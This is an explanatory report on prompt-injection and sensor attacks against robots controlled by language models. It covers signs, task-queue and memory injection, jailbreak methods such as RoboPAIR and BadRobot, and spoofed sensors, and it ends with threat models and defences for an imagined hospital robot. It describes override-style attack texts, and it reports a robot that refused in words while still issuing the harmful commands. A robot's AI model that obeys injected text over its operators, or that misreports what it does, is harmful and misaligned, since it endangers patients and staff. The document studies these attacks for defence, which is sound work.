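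The definition of success matters almost as much. Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker's chosen word appeared anywhere in the output. In their question-and-answer tests, an attack could therefore count as a success even if the model wrote that it was ignoring a sign telling it to stop. The problem is smaller on the real vehicle, where the model chose from a short list of actions. The glasses study was stricter for wrong directions, counting an attack as successful only if the model gave the false answer without attributing it to the sign. Under that rule, nearly all the successes in the basket test might have counted as failures, because the models mentioned the note. Attacks on GPT-4o had a 0% success rate for wrong directions in the glasses study and 95% for navigation on the vehicle, and the two definitions may account for part of that gap.

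The measured success rate also depends on which signs are tested. Burbano and colleagues, Ling and colleagues and both groups led by Li searched for effective wording before measuring success, whereas Samarakoon and colleagues averaged over every note they wrote. Leaving out their five ordinary labels, which never worked, would have raised GPT-4o's rate from 27% to 36%.

A sign could also delay a robot's decision without changing it, which none of these rates would measure. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for longer than it needs to. The delay matters because a robot that correctly decides to brake may do so too late to avoid a collision.

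### Would newer models do better?

Most of the models in these experiments are old. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and the newest models in the robot tests, such as GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, date from 2025. The glasses study also included Gemini 3 Flash, which followed the printed text in 41% of trials at one metre, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which followed it in 12%. There seems to be no published test of written signs on the strongest models of late 2026, although MotorMind's developers have used one of them, GPT-6 Astra, to control a robot arm.

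The older results don't show whether newer models will follow written signs more or less often. Newer models may be better at telling a user's order from a notice on the wall, but they can probably also read smaller and more distant text. In the glasses study, larger models were generally easier to mislead, although the Claude models were among the more resistant. Qwen3-VL-235B followed the printed text every time in three of the six tasks, while a much smaller Qwen model did so in none.

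There is also little evidence about VLAs, since all these experiments used models that answer in words. A VLA may be able to follow a written sign if it has kept its language ability, but probably not if it has lost that ability, as NEO-VLA did in one test.

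## What can text delivered through software do?

Digital prompt injection can make a robot abandon its task, break things or stand still, at least in simulators, where researchers have run most of the tests. The injected text arrives complete, whereas a robot may pass a written sign without being able to read it.

Two studies from 2026 provide most of the measurements. Both describe attacks through a sensor, such as a camera or LiDAR, but insert the attacker's text or data into the software behind the sensor, so they are better evidence about attacks through software than about attacks that use signs or sounds.

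### Five routes into a robot

The hospital robot's task queue is the most obvious route for an injected instruction, because anyone who can edit a delivery job can add one. An instruction could also arrive in a document the robot retrieves, such as a ward's visiting rules, or in a result from a software tool, such as a lift-booking service. Other possible routes are any notes the robot keeps from earlier trips and messages from any robots it works with.

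Some of these routes exist in current products. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model can call Google Search or any developer-defined function, and several robots can use it to work together in a shared space.

The routes differ in who can write to them and in how long an attacker's text could keep having an effect.

| Route | Who might be able to add text | How long the text could matter |
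|---|---|---|
| Task queue | Anyone who can create or edit a job | One job |
| Retrieved document | Anyone who can edit the file or web page | Until someone corrects it |
| Tool result | Whoever runs the tool or supplies its data | One answer, unless the robot stores it |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose words the robot saves | Until someone deletes the entry |
| Another robot's message | Anyone who has already misled that robot | As long as the robots keep exchanging messages |

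Researchers have hardly tested the routes through memory and retrieved documents on robots, as Liu and colleagues' counts showed.

### Who is giving the order?

In a jailbreak, an authorised user gets a model to do something its developers tried to prevent, as when a nurse persuades a hospital robot to block a fire exit. A prompt injection comes from someone without authority to instruct the model, such as a stranger who edits the robot's delivery job to send samples elsewhere.

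Jailbreaks and prompt injections need different protection. Checking who sent an order could stop the stranger but not the nurse. Safety training might stop the nurse, but it is less likely to stop the stranger, because taking samples to another building is harmless in itself. An attack can also be both, as when text in a room leads a robot to plan something violent that its user never asked for. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) treats jailbreaks and prompt injections as separate classes, and adds another for backdoors, which attackers plant during training.

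Two methods from 2024, RoboPAIR and BadRobot, made robot jailbreaks widely known. RoboPAIR uses one language model to rewrite a harmful request until the robot's model complies with it. Robey explains in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog* that it worked on a self-driving model, a wheeled research robot and the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog. Dorzhiev notes that RoboPAIR's reported 100% success rate came from five trials per condition. An attack that works 60% of the time would succeed in all five trials about 8% of the time.

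BadRobot used spoken conversation to jailbreak robots that handle objects. It showed that a model could refuse a request in words while still producing the commands to carry it out, a weakness that chatbots don't have in the same form. A test that counted only refusals would record such an attack as failed even if the robot was carrying out the request.

These experiments show that a harmful request can make a robot move, but they don't show whether an outsider could get a request to the model. *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) examined prompt injection, but larger experiments on it came only in 2026.

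### Breaking a mug in a simulated kitchen

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) attacked LLaMAR, a research system in which a language model controls one or more simulated household robots. At each step the model, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2024), updates the plan, chooses the next action and judges which parts of the task are complete. A conventional program separately checked what had happened in the simulated kitchen, so a misled model couldn't distort the results.

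In the main test, one robot had 30 steps to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The attacker had either a short goal, to break a mug and an egg, or a long one, to put a knife in the microwave and close the door, which takes four actions in the right order.

In "direct" injection, the researchers added the attacker's text to the task instruction, as an attacker with access to the task queue might. In "indirect" injection, they added it to the robot's list of observations, to represent a printed notice in the kitchen. The attacker could watch the kitchen and knew the robots' names, but not how the system arranged its prompts.

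The table shows the results for the short goal. The percentages are shares of the attacker's actions, not of trials, so 50% could mean the robot broke one of the two objects in every run. "Attempted" means the model chose the action, and "completed" means the simulator carried it out.

| Type of text | Where it was added | Attempted | Completed | Runs in which all the food reached the fridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
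| No attack | – | – | – | 7/10 |
| Plain order | Task instruction | 50% | 50% | 3/5 |
| Plain order | Observations | 20% | 20% | 4/5 |
| Claim of authority | Task instruction | 50% | 50% | 0/5 |
| Claim of authority | Observations | 50% | 50% | 0/5 |
| False warning about the objects | Task instruction | 60% | 60% | 0/5 |
| False warning about the objects | Observations | 70% | 70% | 2/5 |
| False report that the fridge is faulty | Task instruction | 0% | 0% | 0/5 |
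| False report that the fridge is faulty | Observations | 40% | 20% | 0/5 |
| Order written like a software command | Task instruction | 60% | 60% | 1/5 |
| Order written like a software command | Observations | 70% | 70% | 2/5 |

A plain order had less effect when placed among the observations than in the task instruction, so the model seems to have distinguished the two to some extent. A claim of authority, a false warning or a command format removed most of that difference. With five runs of two actions each, the difference between 60% and 70% is one action.

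The false report about the fridge included an instruction to put the food somewhere else, but in nine of ten runs the robot did neither that nor its original job. An attacker who wanted only to stop the robot would have succeeded. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, produced a similar effect in four vision-language models by inserting short phrases that resembled safety alerts into a robot's audio channel. This kind of attack is hard to prevent because a robot should usually stop when someone warns it of a danger.

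### How many attacks fully succeeded?

The attempted and completed rates in the kitchen were almost identical. Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that the steps between the model's decision and the robot's action provided no accidental defence. That is true of this simulator, where the robot breaks a mug by issuing one command. A real arm has to find, grip and lift the mug, and may fail at any of these steps, so the similar rates are weak evidence about physical robots.

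The paper also sorts the runs by outcome, and those figures are easy to misread. It counts 35 of the 50 short-goal runs as achieving the attacker's goal. But the robot completed an average of only 45% of the attacker's actions, and

0.45 × 50 = 22.5

so at most 22 runs could have completed everything the attacker wanted. At least 13 of the 35 must have been partial successes. For the long goal, the paper counts 19 of 30 runs as achieving it, while the average completion of 30% allows for no more than nine complete sequences. A run in which the robot only picked up the knife may have counted as a success.

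In eight of the short-goal runs, the robot did at least some of the attacker's work and also put all the food in the fridge. If the hospital checked only whether the samples had arrived, it would miss an attack like this.

The damage also depended on the robot's assigned task. When the task was to put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge, the robot broke the mug before using it in 19 of 20 runs, so it could no longer finish even if it went back to work. When the task was to slice food, the claim of authority led the robot to complete 90% of the attacker's actions, up from 50% in the main test. Nagaraja and colleagues think this is because the slicing task took it past the egg.

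The slicing results also show the limits of the simulator, which lets a robot slice an egg that is already broken. In one attack condition, the robot finished its job in four of five runs, compared with two of ten without an attack, although the attack is unlikely to make a real robot better at its job.

### When did the route matter?

Where the text entered made little difference for the short goal but a large difference for the long goal. The table compares the three types of text that the researchers tested with both goals.

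| Attacker's goal | Actions completed, text in task instruction | Actions completed, text in observations |
|---|---|---|
| Break two objects | 57% | 63% |
| Put a knife in the microwave (four steps) | 45% | 15% |

Fifteen per cent of four actions is 0.6 actions per run on average, so the text in the observations rarely got the robot far into the sequence.

Nagaraja and colleagues explain that the planning step reads the task instruction and builds the attacker's goal into the plan, while text in the observations reaches only the step that chooses the next action. This doesn't fit well with a later experiment in the same paper, in which the planning step read one robot's altered observations and added the attacker's actions to the plan in three of five runs. The second robot ignored those additions and kept to its task instruction. The results may therefore depend less on which step reads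 the text than on the extra weight the model gives to the task instruction.

If an attack needs several steps, someone who can edit the task queue is probably a greater danger than someone with a poster. But many harmful changes to a delivery don't need several steps. To send the samples to the wrong building, an attacker only has to supply one false destination, and the robot would plan the route itself. The short-goal results may therefore be a better guide for the hospital.

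### Can an attack spread between robots?

When there are several robots, LLaMAR puts all their observations in one prompt and asks the model to choose their next actions together. Nagaraja and colleagues placed a false warning in one robot's observations and recorded whether the other robots acted on it. They always listed the robots in the order Alice, Bob and Charlie.

| Robots in the kitchen | Robot with the altered observations | Other robots that did the attacker's work |
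|---|---|---|
| Two | Alice | Bob, in 5 of 5 runs |
| Two | Bob | None |
| Three | Alice | Bob in 3 of 5 runs, Charlie in 3 of 5 |
| Three | Charlie | None |

In both two-robot conditions, the robots attempted 80% of the attacker's actions and completed 80%. When the warning was in Alice's observations, Alice mostly kept putting food away while Bob did most of the breaking. If Bob broke the mug, an investigator who checked only Bob's observations would find nothing wrong with them.

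The paper concludes that an attack spreads only to robots listed later in the prompt, because the model has already chosen Alice's action before it reaches the text in Bob's observations. That can't be the full explanation, because the model receives all the observations in one prompt before it writes any of the actions. The model may tend to give extra jobs to robots later in the list, which would also explain why Bob did more of the breaking when both robots had the false warning. Changing the order of the names would help test this, but Alice always came first.

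The samples are also small. When the researchers repeated the first condition in the table, Bob acted on the warning in three of five runs instead of all five.

In these tests, one model controlled all the robots and gave one robot a job because of text meant for another. The robots did not send each other messages. Robots that run separate models and exchange messages might behave differently. Dorzhiev cites another study in which a single compromised robot spread unsafe behaviour through a team.

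A test in the same kitchen provides a little evidence about stored memory. The researchers gave each robot its own call to the model to keep the robots' observations separate, but left their shared memory in place. They then put new text in Alice's observations that presented the attacker's goal as a way to help with Bob's task. The false claim entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's written reasons in four, but Bob acted on it in only one, after finishing the assigned job. Attack text can therefore stay in a robot's memory without any visible effect, and a hospital would have to inspect the memory to find it.

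### Are larger models safer?

In RIPA, Dorzhiev tested five language models as controllers for a simulated wheeled robot. The robot read a label with an instruction to move to zone A, and the attacker's text was meant to send it to zone B instead. An attack counted as successful if the software turned the model's answer into a command to move to zone B, so the success rate doesn't measure physical movement.

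One of the three attack texts openly told the model to disregard its earlier instruction, another imitated a message from the system, and the third used formatting like the markers that separate instructions in a prompt. Each model received each text 100 times.

| Model | Size, in billions of parameters | Open override | Imitation system message | Imitation formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
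| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284, of which about 13 are active at once | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Vulnerability didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. The smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter model obeyed every attack, while two models in between always resisted the open override. Dorzhiev suggests that those two had learned to reject the familiar wording of override attacks, but did not test this. The results show that a large model isn't automatically safe, but they can't isolate the effect of size because the models also differ in their makers and training, and there is only one of each size.

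As in the basket test, the repeated runs measure how reliably one text works, not how a model responds to different attacks. Most of the results are exactly 0% or 100%. The exception is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which seemed to obey the third text every time after five runs, but the rate over 100 runs was 61%. In 15 of those 100 runs, the model answered too late and the test counted the attack as a failure. Among the 85 answers that arrived in time, the rate was about 72% (61/85).

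The robot's real order and the attack also arrived in the same message. RIPA's controller takes its destination from the label, so a model that went to zone B was following the last instruction from its only source of instructions. This resembles an attack on the task queue more than a sign that contradicts a nurse's order. The high rates fit the pattern in the tests of written signs, where text seemed to have the most influence when there was no separate, conflicting user order.

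### What if the text doesn't get through?

For an attack that starts in the physical world, the chance of success is roughly

P(success) = P(the text or data gets through) × P(the robot acts on it, once it has got through)

The two studies mainly measure the last term. Nagaraja and colleagues call their second route a printed notice, but LLaMAR has no character recognition, so they added the notice's words to the list of observations. They describe the results as an upper bound because a real camera would miss or misread some of the text. The bound applies only to the texts they tried, since an attacker could write more effective ones.

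In RIPA, the inputs for all three sensor routes also enter the system after the physical sensor. For the camera, Dorzhiev generated five images in software. Character recognition read the text in all of them, but that test measured whether a filter would block the text, not how the robot moved. For the microphone, Dorzhiev fed synthetic speech recordings directly to transcription software instead of playing them aloud. The software transcribed each recording once, and the model received that same transcript 30 times.

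DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the instructions in the three transcripts in 100%, 100% and 97% of runs. The 97% was for the attack that used imitation formatting. Transcription had garbled its formatting markers, but it still succeeded more often than the typed version, so the words probably mattered more than the formatting.

The false LiDAR distances entered through the middleware, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash turned or stopped as the attacker intended in all 90 runs. Dorzhiev points out that this is expected because the model had no other information to check the distances against. The runs show what happens when a robot trusts false distances, but not whether a laser aimed at a real LiDAR could create them.

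If half the written signs reached the model intact and it followed 90% of those, the attack would succeed 45% of the time. By contrast, if an attacker has permission to edit a job in the task queue, the software delivers their instructions exactly as typed, unless a filter intervenes. The main uncertainty for that route is how easily an outsider can get permission.

Rates measured on software agents leave out physical execution. An agent like the one in Ye and colleagues' tests can leak a file with one command, but a robot also has to carry the command out physically, so the same rate of obedience could lead to fewer completed actions. But deleting a message can't undo physical damage, such as a broken mug. A low rate for a software agent also shows little about a robot that uses the same model, because the robot's developers may have written different instructions and connected different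 sources of text.

Newer models might resist these attacks better. Most of the models in the two robot studies date from 2024 or 2025, and none is among the strongest of late 2026.

### The robot dog at Black Hat

At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 presented attacks that made a real robot, a Unitree Go2, behave aggressively. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reported that the robot ran on newer models, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, and that the attack came only through its camera and microphone. BT6 did not change the robot's firmware or steal a password.

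The demonstration therefore injected prompts through the robot's sensors, not through software. In one test, speech near the robot entered the model's context and changed the robot's behavior. In another, the camera read a QR code containing an order to run at a person. Unlike most signs, a QR code can be seen but not read by people nearby.

BT6 also described cases in which the attacker's text replaced the operator as the source of orders, or led the robot to delay or reinterpret later commands. An operator's order to stop isn't a dependable safeguard if it can fail in this way. Antipov gives no success rate or number of trials, so the demonstration shows that such an attack is possible on a commercial robot, but not how often it works.

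### Attackers who don't need the model

The same team found ordinary software flaws in the Go2, including some that let an attacker run code on it over a local network, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. An earlier study of the robot, *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), identified ten weaknesses in its wireless connections, phone app, cloud service and hardware ports. One allowed a local service to accept forged commands. An attacker who can use such a flaw doesn't have to mislead the language model.

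RIPA's LiDAR attack raises the same question. As Dorzhiev acknowledges, an attacker who can publish false distances in an unprotected system could also publish movement commands. The reason to publish false distances instead would be to hide the attack. The logs would show a robot stopping for an obstacle, which looks normal, but a movement command that the model never issued might stand out.

Text can also be the first step towards controlling a robot's software. Chaos Computer Club's *Skynet Starter Kit*, the summary of a conference talk, describes how a single spoken or typed sentence jailbroke the language-model agent on a Unitree humanoid robot. The researchers then used the agent to run their own code with full control of the robot's computer. By also exploiting a flaw in the company's cloud service, they could take over any Unitree robot connected to the internet.

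## How should the threat models differ?

Attackers who can't take over a robot's computer have to work through something the robot senses or reads, so a threat model for them should start with what they can access. A physical attack needs a person or an object near the robot, but no account or network connection. Digital prompt injection needs a way to put text into software the robot uses, but one piece of text may reach many robots.

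### What does each attacker need?

Most of the threat models come from the attack studies themselves. For signal injection, another source is *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024), a detailed study of attacks on the sensors of drones, wheeled vehicles and underwater vehicles that ran ordinary autopilot software, with no language model.

The table compares four kinds of attack. Each column draws on the work named in its first row unless the entry names another source. A dagger (†) marks an entry based on judgement.

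| | Signal injection | Printed patch | Written sign | Digital prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Lu and colleagues; Kim and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Burbano and colleagues | Nagaraja and colleagues |
| Access | Can send signals into sensors but not alter digital data | Can put one patch in view but not change the model or instruction | Can show text to the camera but not touch the robot or its software | Can change the task instruction, for example through a task queue |
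| Nearness | Up to 110 metres for a laser in Sugawara and colleagues' tests | The patch must be in view, but the attacker can leave† | The sign must be in view, but the attacker can leave† | None† |
| Equipment | A transmitter, laser or loudspeaker that suits the sensor | A printer, and computing power to design the patch | A poster or removable display | An ordinary computer† |
| Knowledge | Nothing about the model, though knowing the vehicle's set-up helps | The model's parameters, or the movements it predicts | The task, the developers' instructions and the model's answers | That a language model does the planning, and the robots' names |
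| Control over the outcome | A failed task, unstable movement or a crash | One chosen movement while the patch is in view | A chosen decision | A chosen task, which may have several steps |
| Robots reached | Those within range† | Those that see a copy† | Those that can read it† | All that receive the text† |
| Duration | While the attacker transmits | While the patch is in view | Until someone removes it | Many later tasks if the robot stores the text, according to Liu and colleagues |
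| Traces left | Possibly nothing at the scene | The patch, unless someone takes it away† | Nothing at the scene if the attacker clears the display | The text, and perhaps a record of the account† |
| Risk of being seen | Depends on where the equipment has to stand† | Mainly while putting it up† | High, because people can read it† | Low in person, but logs may identify the account† |

The row on the number of robots reached rests entirely on judgement because these studies model attacks on one robot or a small team. Nagaraja and colleagues modelled the most robots, up to three. Their attacker can write an injection without privileged access, as they say, but needs either permission or a security flaw to change a task queue. Their threat model doesn't cover how the attacker would get that permission or find a flaw. They also assume the robot has no filter for injected text.

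An attacker's knowledge of a robot is separate from their access to it. A visitor to the hospital might know everything about the robot's model without having an account, and a contractor with an account might know nothing about the model. In their survey of attacks on embodied agents, Liu and colleagues add a "system-level" attacker to the usual black-box and white-box ones. This attacker can reach the robot's internal messages, network or login credentials. They treat physical nearness as a further dimension.

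### Why do some sensor attacks fail?

A sensor attack can fail even when the attacker is close enough and has the right transmitter. Kim and colleagues studied six types of attack, each in two versions. One was the attack as earlier researchers had demonstrated it, and the other was a worst case in which the attacker overcomes every technical limit, for example by disturbing all of a drone's motion sensors at once. Six of these 12 attacks failed when the team first tried to reproduce them.

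The results depended on the type of vehicle, its sensors, its control software, the software version, the driving or flight mode, the settings and the surroundings. A counterfeit-GPS attack failed at first because the vehicle's receiver also used other satellite systems and its software also estimated its movement from motion sensors. After the team met the necessary conditions and adjusted the attacks, 11 of the 12 worked.

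Kim and colleagues then checked how often these conditions held in 30,059 logs from real users. On average, 57% of the vehicles' configurations were open to an attack. That average has limited generality because 29,958 of the logs came from users of one autopilot program, PX4, and it includes worst-case attacks that nobody has demonstrated. None of the 101 logs from the other program, ArduPilot, met the conditions for the demonstrated sound attack to crash the vehicle, but 64% met them for the worst-case version. Most of the vehicles had spare motion sensors, and only the worst-case attacker could disturb them all at once.

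The attacker's knowledge also made a large difference. An attacker with no information about a vehicle's set-up could crash an average of 25.5% of the PX4 vehicles, while one who knew the set-up and chose the most suitable attack could crash 77.1%. These figures come from matching simulated attacks to logs, so they measure how many vehicles had the necessary weaknesses, not how often an attacker could get close enough to exploit them.

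The hospital robot's wheels help protect it from sound attacks. In the same study, a sound attack that crashed a drone didn't harm a wheeled vehicle, which doesn't need its motion sensors to stay upright. But wheeled vehicles depend heavily on position sensors such as satellite receivers. Kim and colleagues add that false satellite signals can work better near buildings, where the real ones are harder to receive, so the yard between the wards and the laboratory may be a weak point.

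The same approach could work for text. A sign can affect a robot only if the robot can read it while passing, its model gives the text weight, and its task leaves it some choice. An injected document can affect a robot only if the robot retrieves it. A hospital could use its records to count the robots that meet these conditions, though there seems to be no published count of this kind for robots controlled by language models.

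### One text, many robots

A digital attacker can send the same text to more robots with almost no extra effort, while a physical attacker has to wait for robots to pass or put up more signs.

Eiliko, a toy companion robot that talks through a language model, illustrates the difference. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes how the security researcher Sammy Azdoufal used weaknesses in the maker's online service to change the memory of a reporter's robot. The robot then called the reporter by the wrong name and insisted that the Earth was flat. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car, so the change didn't remove every safeguard. Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to the whole fleet at once.

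Azdoufal could access conversations from what appeared to be the whole fleet, which makes the claim plausible, but the published demonstration changed only one robot. The attack also relied on a poorly protected service, whereas a pure prompt injection would only need the robot to read the attacker's text.

Stored memory can also make an attack last longer. Liu and colleagues argue that a robot may keep retrieving planted text as if it were past experience, and that software that summarises old memories could make the text a lasting part of them. The survey of world models by Liu and colleagues adds that an attacker could persistently bias a robot through tools and software updates. Both surveys mostly reason from how the systems work. In the kitchen tests, a false claim in the robots' shared memory rarely changed what a robot did.

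Some invented numbers show how reach can outweigh a high success rate. Suppose the maker of the hospital robot has 500 of them in different hospitals, and all of them read the same document on delivery rules. An attacker edits the document, and the new text misleads 5% of the robots:

500 × 0.05 = 25 robots

A second attacker puts a sign beside a lift in one hospital. Four robots pass it each day, and it misleads half of them:

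4 × 0.5 = 2 robots a day

The sign is ten times as likely to mislead any one robot, but the document misleads more than ten times as many robots on the first day. If each robot reads the document only once, the sign will have misled as many robots as the document after twelve and a half days.

The average of 25 can also mislead, because the 500 robots probably run the same model with the same instructions and so may succeed or fail together. In Dorzhiev's tests, most attack texts worked on a given model either every time or never. In the extreme case, "5%" would mean a one-in-twenty chance of misleading all 500 robots, which still averages 25. The maker could probably cope with 25 wrong deliveries in different hospitals, but 500 at once would be a much bigger problem.

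How long an attack lasts and how much harm each error does can change the ranking. The table varies the invented example.

| Invented conditions | Document | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| First day, as above | 25 errors | 2 errors |
| Staff correct the document after 50 robots have read it, but nobody removes the sign for 30 days | 2.5 errors | 60 errors |
| Each document error costs one hour of staff time, and each sign error costs 20 | 25 hours | 40 hours on the first day |
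| The 25 misled robots store the text and repeat the error daily for 30 days, and the sign also stays up | 750 errors | 60 errors |

In general, the expected harm is

robots exposed per day × success rate × harm per error × days until someone stops it

Published experiments measure the second term. The hospital has to estimate the others itself, and the last depends partly on who is likely to notice the attack. Any nurse waiting for the lift can read a sign, but the shared document may go unopened for months.

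### When are physical attacks wide and digital ones narrow?

A permanent sign can last longer than a digital attack. One attacker in Burbano and colleagues' threat model owns a rooftop and can leave a message there for any drone that looks down. Printed text also worked well at night in tests by Ling and colleagues, so a sign could work around the clock. Ma and colleagues say that altered surroundings can keep misleading robots after their owners change the model or update the software. But models obeyed different notes in the basket test, so a new model might ignore an old sign. A sign also affects only the robots that pass it.

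An attacker can share a patch design as a file, but someone has to put up each printed copy. Han and colleagues compute one patch to work across many scenes and tasks, so an attacker would not need a new design for every room. With white-box access, even a patch covering 2% of the image made OpenVLA fail 77% of simulated tasks, and one covering 5% made it fail 99%. A shared design is most dangerous to a fleet of robots that run the same model, since patches computed from one model can have little effect on another.

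Digital injection becomes much harder when few people can write to the sources a robot reads. If only three pharmacists can edit the task queue, an outsider has to find a flaw or use a stolen login, which may leave a record. It would be easier for the outsider to tape a note to a wall where the robot will see it.

A credential stolen from one robot can also let an attacker command many others. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes Shark robot vacuums that used digital certificates to identify themselves to an online service. A researcher found that someone with the certificate from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region. The researcher tested this on two vacuums and saw about 674,000 devices give the kind of reply associated with the command feature. An attacker with physical possession of one robot could therefore have reached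 a large fleet. The maker has since fixed the flaw.

Some software attacks also require the attacker to be nearby. The same article reports that researcher Olivier Laflamme could take control of a Unitree G1 humanoid from within Bluetooth range, and that one hacked robot could pass the attack to the next. He tested the spread between two robots in one room. Neither the vacuum nor the humanoid attack was a prompt injection, but both show why "digital" is too broad a category for a threat model. The model should specify whether the attacker needs an account, a stolen credential, access to the local network or only an internet connection.

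Some evidence suggests that attackers can often gain access easily. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group of security researchers, published a database of known weaknesses in December 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., attackers could exploit 167 of the database's 255 robot-specific weaknesses (65.5%) over a network without logging in or getting a user to do anything. The database covers disclosed flaws, so the percentage doesn't apply to robots in general.

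### Stopping a robot, causing an error or choosing its action

Kim and colleagues classify attacks by whether they make a vehicle fail its mission, move unstably or crash. Threat models for robots that follow language instructions need another category, because text can make a robot competently carry out a task for an attacker.

An attacker's easiest aim is usually to cause any error at all. In *When Alignment Fails* (2025), a patch on the robot's arm made a VLA fail every simulated task, but adding random black and white dots to the images also made it fail about 85% of the time. An attacker who only wants a robot to fail may not need a carefully computed pattern.

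Stopping a robot can be even easier, since a false safety warning may be enough. Making it perform an action the attacker chooses is usually harder. The table gives an example of the evidence for each aim.

| Attack | Stop the robot | Cause any error | Cause a chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal injection | A real self-driving vehicle stopped for a ghost wall | A real arm completed only 5% of its tasks under camera attacks | Real voice products obeyed injected commands, but there is no clear result for VLA-controlled arms |
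| Printed patch | A real arm froze while the patch was in view | A real arm's success rate fell from 71.6% to 23.0% | A real arm moved forward as the attacker intended, in a demonstration |
| Written sign | Models planning for simulated home robots gave up harmless jobs | Signs misled a real vehicle's model about a blocked path | A simulated drone flew to the roof the attacker chose |
| Digital prompt injection | A simulated robot gave up its job after a false fault report | Simulated robots left their tasks unfinished | A simulated robot broke the objects the attacker named |

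Digital injection has the widest potential reach but the weakest physical evidence, because all the examples of it come from simulators. In the Black Hat demonstration that Antipov reported, a real robot dog performed an action the attacker chose, but that attack came through the robot's sensors.

### Who might attack the hospital robot?

The hospital can combine these differences in a threat model based on people and what they can reach. The entries below are judgements about the imaginary hospital.

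| Attacker | What the attacker can reach | Most worrying aim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor in a corridor | Camera and microphone of passing robots | Sending one robot to the wrong place | Staff may notice, and few robots pass |
| Person outside the building | Satellite receiver in the yard, and perhaps a microphone near a window | Stopping a robot or giving it a false position | Range and line of sight |
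| Employee or contractor | Task queue, camera and microphone | Choosing a false destination | Account records and colleagues |
| Outsider with a stolen login | Task queue, from anywhere | Redirecting or stopping many deliveries | Getting the login |
| Person who can edit a shared document | Every robot that retrieves it | Misleading the whole fleet | The text may rarely work |

Most of the experiments give the attacker a single route, which makes it easy to overlook employees as possible attackers. An employee may be able to use several routes, and already knows the building, the delivery times and which errors staff would mistake for ordinary faults.

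Attackers' aims also differ in how much harm they can do. One robot that stops in a corridor is a nuisance, but a fleet that stops during an emergency could delay urgent samples in every hospital that uses the fleet. A false destination may do more harm than a stop, even when it affects only one robot, because the delivery can look normal until laboratory staff ask where the samples are. The hospital should therefore rank each combination of attacker and aim, because a single ranking of signals, patches, signs and documents would hide these differences.

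### Has anyone attacked such robots outside research?

There is little public evidence of malicious attacks on robots controlled by language models or VLAs. Researchers carried out all the attacks on the robot dog, the Eiliko toy, the Unitree humanoid and the Shark vacuums. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports no public evidence that criminals used the vacuum flaw, and the 674,000 figure is the number of devices the researcher saw on the network, not the number hacked.

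People outside research have spoofed the satellite navigation of ships and aircraft, so some attackers have the equipment and the motive to send false signals. These incidents don't show whether anyone has aimed such signals at an AI-controlled robot.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. A hospital could easily record a successful attack as an ordinary fault, and a company that finds malicious text in its robots' memory may not announce it.

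In the Robotic Hacking Community's database of known weaknesses, only about half of the robot-specific entries (127 of 255) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the entries for AI software. The group judged that 81 of the robot entries could seriously affect physical safety, but that figure is not a count of recorded attacks.

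## Which defences protect what the robot senses?

Existing defences can stop some false sensor readings and many printed patches, but each depends on an assumption about the attacker, and none stops attacks that use written signs. Researchers have tried four approaches.

| Approach | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening and interference detection | Keeps unwanted energy out of the sensor, or raises an alarm when some gets in | The energy leaves a trace that an ordinary scene wouldn't |
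| Comparing sensors | Checks whether independent readings agree | The attacker can't falsify all of them consistently |
| Training on disturbed inputs | Teaches the model to act correctly on damaged pictures | Real attacks resemble the ones used in training |
| Freshness checks | Tests whether a reading responds to something the robot has just done | The attacker can't predict or copy the response in time |

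### Keeping interference out, or noticing it

Engineers can protect a sensor by adding shielding and filters or by changing how software reads it. The patent *Protecting motion sensors from acoustic injection attack* describes two software changes that reduce the effect of sound on motion sensors. It builds on work by Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, who studied how attackers can use sound to control an accelerometer's output.

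Ordinary shielding often isn't enough against a deliberate attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier researchers disrupted systems that already met the standards for protection against stray electromagnetic energy. Their detector, from September 2026, looks for the interference rather than trying to block it. It uses a strip of pixels that many image sensors have under a lightproof cover, which manufacturers include to measure black. Injected electromagnetic energy can change these pixels even though light from the scene can't reach them.

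If n is the normal electrical noise in a covered pixel and δ is the amount the attack adds, the pixel's value is

K = n + δ

The detector raises an alarm when K exceeds a threshold θ, which noise alone should rarely reach. The chance that an attack on r rows of the picture escapes is

P(n ≤ θ − δ)^r

Even if an attack had a 90% chance of escaping detection in each row, its chance of escaping in all 50 rows would be about 0.5%. This assumes that the noise in one row is independent of the noise in the next.

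Zhang and colleagues tested four sensor models and set each threshold so that missed attacks and false alarms were equally common. The error rate then ranged from 0.9% to 4.2% of frames, depending on the sensor. The check took about 0.0001 seconds per frame on a small, cheap computer, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for a neural network that did the same job slightly better.

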